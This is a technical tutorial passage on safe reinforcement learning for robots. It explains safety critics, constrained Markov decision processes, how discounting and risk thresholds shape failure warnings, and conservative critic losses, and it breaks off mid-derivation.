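# Safe reinforcement learning with safety critics and reward shaping

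## Reinforcement learning, actor-critic methods and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing the resulting rewards, without being shown the right actions. It suits problems where engineers can easily score success but cannot specify how to achieve it. Teaching a robot to walk is a standard example. Safe reinforcement learning addresses the problem that some errors made during trial and error are too harmful to allow. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the example of robots that work around people and should never injure anyone while exploring.

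One family of methods trains an extra neural network, the safety critic, to predict failure. These methods add parts to ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms and reuse most of their components. The example throughout is a two-legged robot that must walk as fast as it can without falling over.

### States, actions, rewards and values

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, which for the walking robot includes the joint angles, the tilt of the torso and how fast each is changing. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a target position for every joint. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$, which for the robot might be the distance covered during the time step minus a small penalty for effort. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by improving this policy.

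This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$ of states, actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real robots break this assumption because their motors respond late. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) addressed this on a four-legged robot by building each state from the current and the past five observations and actions.

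The agent maximises its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight future rewards get. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run a humanoid robot's policy 50 times a second. At that rate, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reward two seconds away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, while $\gamma = 0.97$ gives it about 5%. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that 0.97 helped with plain walking and 0.99 with copying a human dance.

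The central quantity is the value function $Q$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions gives the state value $V^\pi(s)$. Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derives the Bellman equation from the definition of $Q$ by pulling the first reward out of the sum. What remains is $\gamma$ times another return, which starts one step later:

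$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\big], \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. The agent can therefore correct an estimate after a single step, without waiting for the walk to end. Suppose the current estimate for a long stride is 40. The robot takes the stride, earns a reward of 1, and begins to wobble, and in this new state the next action has an estimated value of 30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 30.7, so the estimate of 40 was too high and should drop.

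### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic algorithms split the work between two kinds of network. The critic $Q_\omega$ estimates return, and training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$L(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\omega(s,a) - (r + \gamma\, Q_\omega(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

The algorithm treats the inner bracket, the target, as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The actor $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. Its updates shift probability towards actions that the critic rates highly, for instance along the direction $\mathbb{E}[\,Q_\omega(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,]$. Early algorithms used the return of whole episodes in place of $Q_\omega$, but those returns vary a lot between episodes. A critic's estimates vary less, but their errors directly affect the policy, so a robot whose critic overrates long strides learns to take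 them.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy using steps the current policy has just taken, then discards them. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from steps taken by older versions of the policy. Reusing old data can make training safer for a robot that can break, because the robot needs fewer new steps and each one is another chance to fall.

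Soft actor-critic is an off-policy algorithm that stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. It adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, and so maximises $\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\,r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,]$. The bonus keeps the agent from settling on the first gait that works. Haarnoja and colleagues added a rule that tunes the temperature $\alpha$ during training to keep average entropy near a target. Two critics train side by side, and the updates use the lower of their estimates because an actor that moves towards high values will also move towards accidental overestimates. The critics' targets come from target networks, copies whose weights slowly follow those of the critics ($\bar\omega \leftarrow \tau\omega + (1-\tau)\bar\omega$, with $\tau$ often 0.005), so that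 the targets do not jump with every update. The actor then minimises $\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - Q_\omega(s,a)$. With this algorithm, the four-legged robot learned to walk in the real world in about 400 episodes and two hours, without prior simulation. A person still had to reset it after falls, and Haarnoja and colleagues warn that too many falls eventually damage the machine.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy. In each round, several copies of the current policy run for a fixed number of steps. For every step the algorithm estimates the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, the amount by which the action turned out better than the critic's value $V(s_t)$ for that state. It then makes several passes of gradient ascent over the batch. Those repeated passes can carry the policy so far from its starting point that the batch no longer describes its behaviour. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues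 (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the movement with a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 20% more likely than it was under the earlier policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same algorithm without clipping averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

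*FastDSAC* (2026) lists both PPO and soft actor-critic among the common training pipelines in robotics. PPO has been the default for policies trained in simulation and then transferred to real robots, largely because it is easy to run across thousands of simulated robots at once. Seo and colleagues have since used a tuned soft actor-critic to train humanoid walking in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, much faster than PPO. In their tests, averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one.

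### Unsafe and irrecoverable states

Ordinary robot training already includes some safety measures. The reward that Seo and colleagues use includes a small bonus for every step the robot stays up and a penalty for tilting the torso, and the episode ends if anything but a foot touches the ground. But these terms are added to the reward for speed, so moving fast enough can outweigh the reward lost by falling. To study safety on its own, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed the bonus for staying up from their walking tasks and defined failure separately from the reward.

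An engineer first lists the states that count as failures, called the unsafe states, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$. Each visit to one is a violation. The list can include states that occur before a robot falls. For humanoid walking, Mestres and colleagues require, among other things, a base height of at least 0.67 metres, a sideways tilt within about 20 degrees and a forward or backward tilt within about 29 degrees. At each step, the environment returns a safety signal of 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if not.

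A state $s$ is irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe ($s \notin \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$) but every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ from it leads into $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$ at some step. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but will do so even if it brakes immediately. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a collision. Similarly, the walking robot is in an irrecoverable state once its torso has pitched so far forward that neither foot can get under it in time.

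An engineer can usually list the unsafe states, but listing the irrecoverable ones would take detailed knowledge of how the robot moves, which the agent is there to learn. The safety signal doesn't directly identify them either, because it stays at 0 until it is too late to avoid the fall. Thomas and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that every irrecoverable state leads to a failure within a horizon $H^*$. For the car, the stopping time limits how far ahead the agent must look. Their definition of irrecoverable states also assumes that each action has one certain outcome. If the ground is slippery or someone may push the robot, states no longer divide cleanly into recoverable and irrecoverable, and it is more useful to estimate the probability of a fall from the current state.

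### Constraints, and three things that "safe" can mean

The usual way to keep safety out of the reward is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function $c$, a discount for costs $\gamma_c$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary process:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

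A problem with several kinds of cost has one such constraint for each. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and much later work follows them. However, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the term "safe RL" as heavily overloaded. In that survey, it can also mean consistent performance, an objective that matches what people intended, or an effective way for humans to intervene. Even in work concerned only with making the agent respect constraints, the term refers to at least three different goals.

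**A limit on expected cost**, the constraint in the formula above, suits costs that add up. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention an electric car whose total energy use must stay within its battery charge. The limit suits failures less well, because an average doesn't show how they are distributed across episodes. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside its tilt limits. Under one policy, it leans too far for one step in every episode. Under another, it stays within the limits in 99 out of 100 episodes and is outside them for 100 steps in the last. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so a limit of 1 allows both.

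**A limit on the probability of failure.** Here the constraint covers the chance that an episode contains any violation at all, $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$. The first of those two policies fails with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.01. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that connects this goal to expected cost:

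$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}})\Big]$$

Keeping the expected number of violations below $\delta$ therefore also keeps the probability of failure below $\delta$, though it may rule out acceptable policies. If the episode ends at the first fall, the number of violations can only be 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of failure.

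Discounting breaks this equivalence, because a fall late in the episode then counts as less than one fall. Mestres and colleagues calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. In a 500-step episode, a per-step cost allowance that would cap the probability of failure at 1% without discounting guarantees a cap of only about 30% with a discount of 0.99. That is a worst case, but it shows why a discounted limit is hard to interpret as a probability. They also tried training directly on the probability constraint, but learning tended to stall, possibly because its signal is so sparse. Their robot experiments use a smoothed cumulative cost instead.

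**Few violations during training.** Both limits above apply to a policy, usually the final one, and don't cover violations that happen while it is being trained. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes at the end of training may satisfy either limit even if it fell in 1,000 of its first 2,000 episodes. In a simulator those falls only use computing time, but on hardware they may destroy the robot. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, describes the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Thomas and colleagues point out that algorithms without a model of the environment typically fall short of this ideal, because they have to experience some violations before they can learn to avoid them. A low number of violations is also not enough by itself, since a robot can avoid falling by never leaving its starting pose.

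Wachi and colleagues sort published methods by when their safety guarantees apply. Their table lists no guarantee, during or after training, for several of the best-known algorithms for expected-cost constraints. Most methods with guarantees at both stages impose a limit at every time step, and stricter limits of this kind usually reduce reward. Calling a method "safe" therefore means little without specifying which quantity is limited and at what stage.

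### Where a safety estimate can act

A safety critic learns from the 0-or-1 signal to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation for a given state and action, so it can warn of a violation before it happens. An algorithm can use this estimate in three places.

A safety critic can estimate the risk of each proposed action, so that the algorithm can reject the action before the robot moves if the risk exceeds a threshold. Recovery RL, which Thomas and colleagues use as a baseline, switches to a separate recovery policy when its critic predicts danger. This can prevent falls during training once the critic is accurate enough. Mestres and colleagues object that filtering individual actions does not directly solve the problem of finding the best policy under a constraint.

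The safety critic's risk estimate can also be part of the policy's objective. The actor's update then balances predicted return against predicted risk, often using a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it. The reward doesn't change, and the reward critic still estimates only speed.

Alternatively, the algorithm can change the reward, either by subtracting a penalty for falls or by reducing the reward for actions that the safety critic rates as risky. The base algorithm then trains on the altered reward without other changes. The penalty for falls is the simplest version. It needs no safety critic and can work well. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to squat, PPO with a safety penalty was about as safe as their constrained method and earned similar reward, provided the penalty had the right weight.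 That weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In their drone experiments, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

Some methods combine these options. Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), which Thomas and colleagues also include in their comparison, rejects actions that its safety critic rates as too risky and adds a Lagrange term to the policy's objective.

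## How a safety critic learns to predict failure

If an episode ends at the first fall, the expected sum of its safety signals is the probability of a fall. Critics already learn expected sums of rewards, so a safety critic can learn this sum in the same way.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, built an early safety critic. Their main example was a tank feeding a distillation column, where the liquid level and concentrations had to stay within limits despite random inflows. They defined risk as the probability of entering an error state. Their algorithm learned this risk alongside the ordinary values with a variant of Q-learning, which updates the value of each action from single steps. A penalty in the reward would also have discouraged errors, but it leaves the probability of an error unknown, so an engineer can't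 set a limit on it. In a small grid world where moves went astray 21% of the time, they limited the risk to 0.13. The policy with the highest reward exceeded that limit from two cells near the error states, while their algorithm's policy stayed below it everywhere outside the error states.

Two papers applied the idea to robots with continuous actions. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, which builds on soft actor-critic. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method of the same name, which uses the same kind of critic.

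### The Bellman equation and the loss

Let $c$ be the safety signal of state $s$, and let $\gamma_s$ be the safety discount. The safety critic estimates

$$Q_{\text{safe}}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_s^k\, c_k \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

where the sum stops at the first violation. As with reward, the first term comes out of the sum, which leaves two cases. If $s$ is unsafe, the episode is over and the value is 1. If $s$ is not unsafe, any violation still lies ahead, and the value is $\gamma_s$ times the expected value one step later. A single equation covers both cases:

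$$Q_{\text{safe}}^\pi(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^\pi(s',a')\big], \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The first $c$ counts a failure that has already happened. In an unsafe state, the factor $(1-c)$ is 0, which makes the rest of its term 0. The expectation averages over the possible next states and the actions the policy may take in them, and $\gamma_s$ gives less weight to failures further in the future.

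Without $(1-c)$, a robot lying on the ground would add 1 at every step. At a safety discount of 0.6, its value would climb to $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$, which is too large to be a probability. With the factor, the right-hand side stays between 0 and 1 as long as the current estimates do. Thananjeyan and colleagues also pass the network's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into this range.

No action follows a fall, so a buffer of ordinary transitions may never record the unsafe state's label. Geibel and Wysotzki solve this by adding an artificial final state. The agent's move from the error state into this final state carries the cost of 1.

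The loss is the squared gap between the two sides of the equation:

$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \big(c + (1-c)\,\gamma_s\, Q_{\bar\psi}(s',a')\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the safety critic's weights and $\bar\psi$ for those of its target network, a slowly updated copy that steadies the targets, as in soft actor-critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two safety critics and use the higher estimate of failure, which is the pessimistic choice, just as the lower of two reward estimates is in soft actor-critic.

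A cost critic's equation is similar, but it omits the factor $(1-c)$ and allows costs of any size. A cost critic estimates the total future cost, while a safety critic estimates whether a first violation will happen. Without discounting, a cost critic would give the two leaning policies from the earlier example the same value, but a safety critic would give them different values. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose 0-or-1 signals partly because engineers can supply them more easily than graded costs.

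An even simpler option is a classifier that predicts only whether the next state is unsafe. This needs no Bellman equation, but it misses dangers that take longer to develop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car accelerating towards a green traffic light. Nothing is wrong at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may no longer have room to stop.

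### A corridor with a pit

A small example shows how the critic learns to predict failure more steps in advance. Four cells, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, with a pit to the right of D. The policy always steps right. The agent starts in A, falls into the pit after four steps, and stores all four transitions. All estimates start at 0, and the safety discount is 0.6. In each sweep, the algorithm applies the Bellman equation once to every stored transition, using the estimates from the previous sweep.

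| After sweep | A | B | C | D | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.216 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first sweep marks only the pit as unsafe. The second gives D the value $0 + 1 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, and the third gives C the value $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The warning moves back one cell per sweep. The agent falls only once because the algorithm can reuse the stored walk.

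The expectation averages over random outcomes. If a railing at D stops the agent half the time, ending the episode safely, D has a value of $0.6 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.3$. The values of C and B are then 0.18 and 0.108.

A neural network learns more slowly than this table. Each update moves its estimates only part of the way, and the target network adds a further delay. With the usual smoothing factor of 0.005, the target network takes about 200 updates to reflect 63% of a change in the critic, and this delay recurs at each step as the risk estimate spreads back from the fall. But a network can generalise, so one fall can also raise the estimated risk in similar states the robot has never visited.

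In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) avoid the gradual spread by labeling each recorded state by whether the robot failed within the next $H$ steps, then training a classifier on those labels. One fall labels all the states in the preceding $H$ steps at once. Unsafe examples further from the failure count for less because their link to it is less certain. The drawback is that someone must choose $H$. In their simulations of a four-legged robot, longer horizons were better at catching failures that develop over several steps, but they made the classifier harder to train and could make it too cautious under unfamiliar conditions.

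### What the discount does to the word "probability"

If the safety discount is 1, the critic's value is the probability that the policy will ever cause a violation. In the corridor without a railing, every cell would have a value of 1. With a lower discount, the value depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would come. If $T$ is the number of steps until the first violation, the value is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma_s^T]$, where episodes that stay safe count as 0. At a discount of 0.6, a value of 0.216 could mean that a fall is certain in three steps or that there is a 36% chance of a fall at the next step. Geibel and Wysotzki note that discounted risk is never higher than the true risk.

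The discounted value is still a probability, but now of a violation occurring before the episode stops at random. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, suppose that the episode may stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma_s$. They prove that their discounted safety value is the probability of staying safe until that stop. The safety critic's value is 1 minus this. At a discount of 0.6, the stop comes after an average of 1.5 further steps, so the critic's value mostly reflects the risk of a violation in the very near future.

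Algorithms discount anyway because it makes learning more stable. With a discount below 1, each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at least that factor, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Li and colleagues point out that the undiscounted equation generally lacks this property. Suppose a policy moves back and forth between cells A and B forever. With a discount of 1, the equation only requires the two cells to have equal values, so an initial estimate of 0.5 for both would never change. With a discount of 0.6, each value must equal 0.6 times the other, so both estimates shrink to the correct value of 0.

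The discount and the risk threshold together determine how early an action can trigger a warning. A certain failure $n$ steps ahead has a value of $\gamma_s^n$ and exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$ only if

$$n < \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln \gamma_s}$$

With a discount of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, the limit is about 2.4 steps. An action that is certain to lead to failure in two steps scores 0.36 and is blocked, but if the failure is three steps away, the action scores 0.216 and is allowed. The table applies the formula to settings from published experiments, assuming a perfectly accurate critic.

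| Task | Safety discount | Risk threshold | Earliest warning of a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps ahead |
| Half-cheetah (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps ahead |
| Four-legged "ant" (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps ahead |
| Humanoid (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step ahead |
| Maze (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps ahead |
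| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps ahead |
| Four-legged robot (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps ahead |

With a threshold of 0.3, the hopper therefore accepts even a certain fall if it is at least three steps away, so the threshold is not a 30% limit on the chance of falling. This can be good enough, but only if the robot can still recover two steps before a fall. The car from the earlier example, 20 metres from a pedestrian and braking as hard as it can, will hit the pedestrian in about 1.4 seconds, which is 14 steps if its controller acts ten times a second. At a discount of 0.6, this certain collision has a value of about 0.0008. The discount would have to be about 0.92 or higher for a threshold of 0.3 to catch it.

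Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics' risk estimates in navigation tasks and found that higher discounts gave earlier warnings. But when the discount was too high, the estimated risk spread across so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Thananjeyan's and Thomas's teams therefore chose the discount and threshold for each task by trial and error. Thomas's team tried only discounts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

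Discounting has the opposite effect on critics that predict success. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a critic that predicts safe arrival at a target. When outcomes are certain, an arrival $N$ steps away has a value equal to the discount to the power $N$. With a discount below 1, this is less than the true value of 1, so the critic errs on the side of caution. The gap shrinks as the discount approaches 1. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that fixed-discount estimates were too conservative compared with the true probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Adding a compensation factor substantially reduced this bias.

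Ascari and colleagues avoid a fixed discount by predicting safety over a limited stretch of behaviour. Their agent chooses among options, such as driving to the next intersection, and the critic estimates the probability of completing the option safely. Because every option ends within a set number of steps, repeated updates still converge to a single value, and that value remains an ordinary probability. But the estimate doesn't cover anything after the option ends, so a car could complete one option safely and still be badly placed for the next.

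### Whose failures the critic predicts

A safety critic's estimate depends on the policy that picks the next action, $a'$. Suppose the agent in the corridor is in D and steps left, away from the pit. If the policy then goes back to stepping right, the agent will fall after three steps in total, and the step left has a value of $0.6 \times 0.36 = 0.216$. If the policy keeps moving left, the same step has a value of 0. With a risk threshold of 0.2, a critic trained for the policy that goes back to stepping right would reject both actions in D, including the step away from the pit.

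Srinivasan and colleagues identify this as a problem with using all of the agent's past data. Early in training, the policy acts almost at random, so a cautious action often precedes a reckless one. A critic trained on those episodes can overestimate the risk of the cautious action. How much this matters depends on where the algorithm gets $a'$. If it takes the next action from the stored data, the targets directly reflect the old policy's reckless actions. If it draws a new action from the current policy, old data mainly affect which states the critic is trained on.

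SQRL addresses this by training the safety critic on data from a policy that the critic already constrains. At regular intervals, the current policy runs for a few episodes while the critic filters out actions above the risk threshold. The critic then learns from these episodes, which are stored in a small separate buffer. A cautious action in this data usually leads to more cautious actions, so it gets a low risk estimate. Although the critic helps produce its own training data, its estimates better reflect how the robot will actually behave.

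In their implementation, however, Srinivasan and colleagues report drawing $a'$ from the unfiltered policy when computing targets, because the critic rates most actions as dangerous early in training and filtering with it would reject many safe ones. The targets therefore reflect riskier behaviour than the filter allows. The paper's safety proof assumes a critic that is exactly right about the filtered policy, so it doesn't directly apply to the critic they trained. In a test with a four-legged robot, continuing to train the critic on the new task significantly increased reward, which they attribute to less pessimistic estimates.

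In Recovery RL, the critic evaluates the task policy and the recovery policy together, because both control the robot. An action that looks risky can have a low predicted risk if the recovery policy usually prevents the failure. But if the recovery policy changes, the critic's estimates have to change too.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, instead evaluate the safest possible behaviour. Their method maximises a special safety reward. In terms of failure, the corresponding equation would be

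$$Q_{\text{safe}}^*(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'} Q_{\text{safe}}^*(s',a')\big]$$

When outcomes are certain, this value is above 0 only if $s$ is already unsafe or the action leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. In the corridor, stepping left from D has a value of 0 even if the current policy is reckless. The critic doesn't depend on the task policy, so it can also protect a robot that is learning a different task. But its estimates are useful only if the robot switches to the safest action when necessary. Choosing the minimum also favours actions whose risk the network underestimates.

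Discounting makes this approach harder, because a distant failure has a value so close to 0 that an irrecoverable state can look safe. Sue and colleagues counter this by penalizing violations more heavily at later time steps. In theory, a threshold of 0 separates safe from irrecoverable states under their safety reward. In a simulated car task, they tuned the threshold to 67.38 to allow for errors in the learned values.

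### Learning from rare failures

A safety critic needs examples of failure, but a successful safety method makes them rare. If a robot falls once in 10,000 steps, a random batch of 256 transitions has only about a 2.5% chance of containing a fall. A critic could then get a low average error by predicting almost no risk anywhere. Ju and colleagues warn that a predictor trained mostly on recent, safe behaviour can lose what it learned about earlier kinds of failure.

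Ju and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from both. The algorithm can then keep training on old failures long after the robot has stopped making them. They argue that this reduces missed warnings and helps keep the probabilities accurate. But oversampling failures can distort those probabilities. If 1% of examples end in failure and a classifier cannot tell which ones, training it on batches that are half failures will make it predict a 50% risk for every example. A threshold chosen for such a critic therefore depends on the sampling ratio as well as the actual danger.

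This remedy also conflicts with SQRL's. Old failures preserve information about rare dangers, while recent episodes show what happens under the current, more careful policy. Both kinds of data support a high failure estimate for a dangerous state only if the current policy would still fail there.

Another way to get enough failures is to collect them deliberately before training. For their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot must pick up one block without toppling others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements near it. Only 363 of the 20,000 transitions in the block data included a violation. For a physical surgical robot, they collected 6,000 transitions with 649 violations. These failures still happen on the robot, but people can supervise them.

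On the block task, Recovery RL performed much worse when its critic and recovery policy were not first trained on the offline data. Stopping their updates during the task hurt performance much less. Performance remained good with only 1,000 offline transitions but dropped significantly with fewer.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was active when violations occurred. In the block task, it was active for at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger, although possibly too late. On the physical robot, where the critic used camera images, the recovery policy was active for none of the violations, so the main weakness there was the critic.

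SQRL collects its early failures during pre-training, in a simulator or on an easier task. Its four-legged robot first learned to move at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. During pre-training, SQRL favours actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, because their outcomes help the critic locate the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. SQRL assumes that the new task involves states and actions the critic has already learned about. Outside that range, the critic's risk estimates may be too high or too low, which is one reason later methods deliberately raise them.

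Ascari and colleagues compared a pre-trained critic with one that learned during the task. In their larger simulated driving map, the version with the pre-trained critic had almost no violations while the policy was learning. The version whose critic learned during the task had 87% fewer violations than the same option-based algorithm without a safety critic. These counts exclude any violations during pre-training, which could also damage a physical robot.

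### Safety labels that depend on history

All of these equations assume that the current state contains enough information to predict failure. Geibel and Wysotzki give an example where it doesn't. If the controller of their tank observes only the time, the state is the same whether the outlet has been open or closed for the last several steps. The tank is more likely to overflow if the outlet has been closed, but the critic can only learn an average of the two risks. Geibel and Wysotzki fix this by adding the past actions to the state.

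Sometimes the label itself depends on history. A robot's motor might tolerate one hard push but overheat after a minute of them, so no single state or action is unsafe. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, address this by learning from whole stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. A recurrent neural network reads the states and actions in order and keeps a summary $h_t$ of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a probability $p_t$, and the product of these probabilities is its estimate that the whole stretch is safe:

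$$\log P(\text{safe}) = \sum_t \log p_t$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a critic can learn with a Bellman equation:

$$Q(s_t,h_t,a_t) = \log p_t + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},h_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Both the critic and the policy receive the summary $h_t$ along with the current state. In Low and Kumar's experiments, a policy that received only the current state could not fully satisfy the history-dependent constraints. Low and Kumar trained the recurrent network on trajectories recorded while an agent learned without any safety constraint.

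## Safety critics that allow for error and rare disasters

A safety critic is least reliable for actions it has no data on, and training a policy to increase reward tends to move it towards such actions. Suppose the walking robot has never taken a stride longer than 0.5 metres, and the reward critic predicts more reward for a stride of 0.7 metres. The safety critic has no data on such strides and estimates their risk at 0.02, when the true risk is 0.4. An algorithm that looks for high reward at low estimated risk will choose this stride because of the safety critic's error.

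The robot discovers that the critic has underestimated an action's risk by falling, but it may never discover an overestimate, because it avoids the action and collects no data to correct the critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry, in which underestimated costs make an agent explore unsafe regions too much, while overestimates in those regions can help by keeping it away. Its method adds a memory-based cost to the critic's targets, which raises the estimates in high-cost regions.

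### Raising the estimates on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, change the loss so that the critic errs towards caution. They need only the 0-or-1 safety signal. Their loss is

$$J(\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big] + w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\psi(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\psi(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

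The first part is the usual squared gap between the estimate and its Bellman target $y$, averaged over the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$. The second part, weighted by $w$, compares two average estimates over the same states. Because training reduces the loss, the minus sign pushes up the estimates for actions the current policy would choose, and the plus sign pushes down the estimates for actions in the buffer. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took these terms from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, and reversed their signs. The original terms keep reward estimates low for unfamiliar actions.

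The size of the push is easy to calculate for a critic that can set the value of each action separately. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of the buffer's actions in state $s$ that are $a$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + w\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

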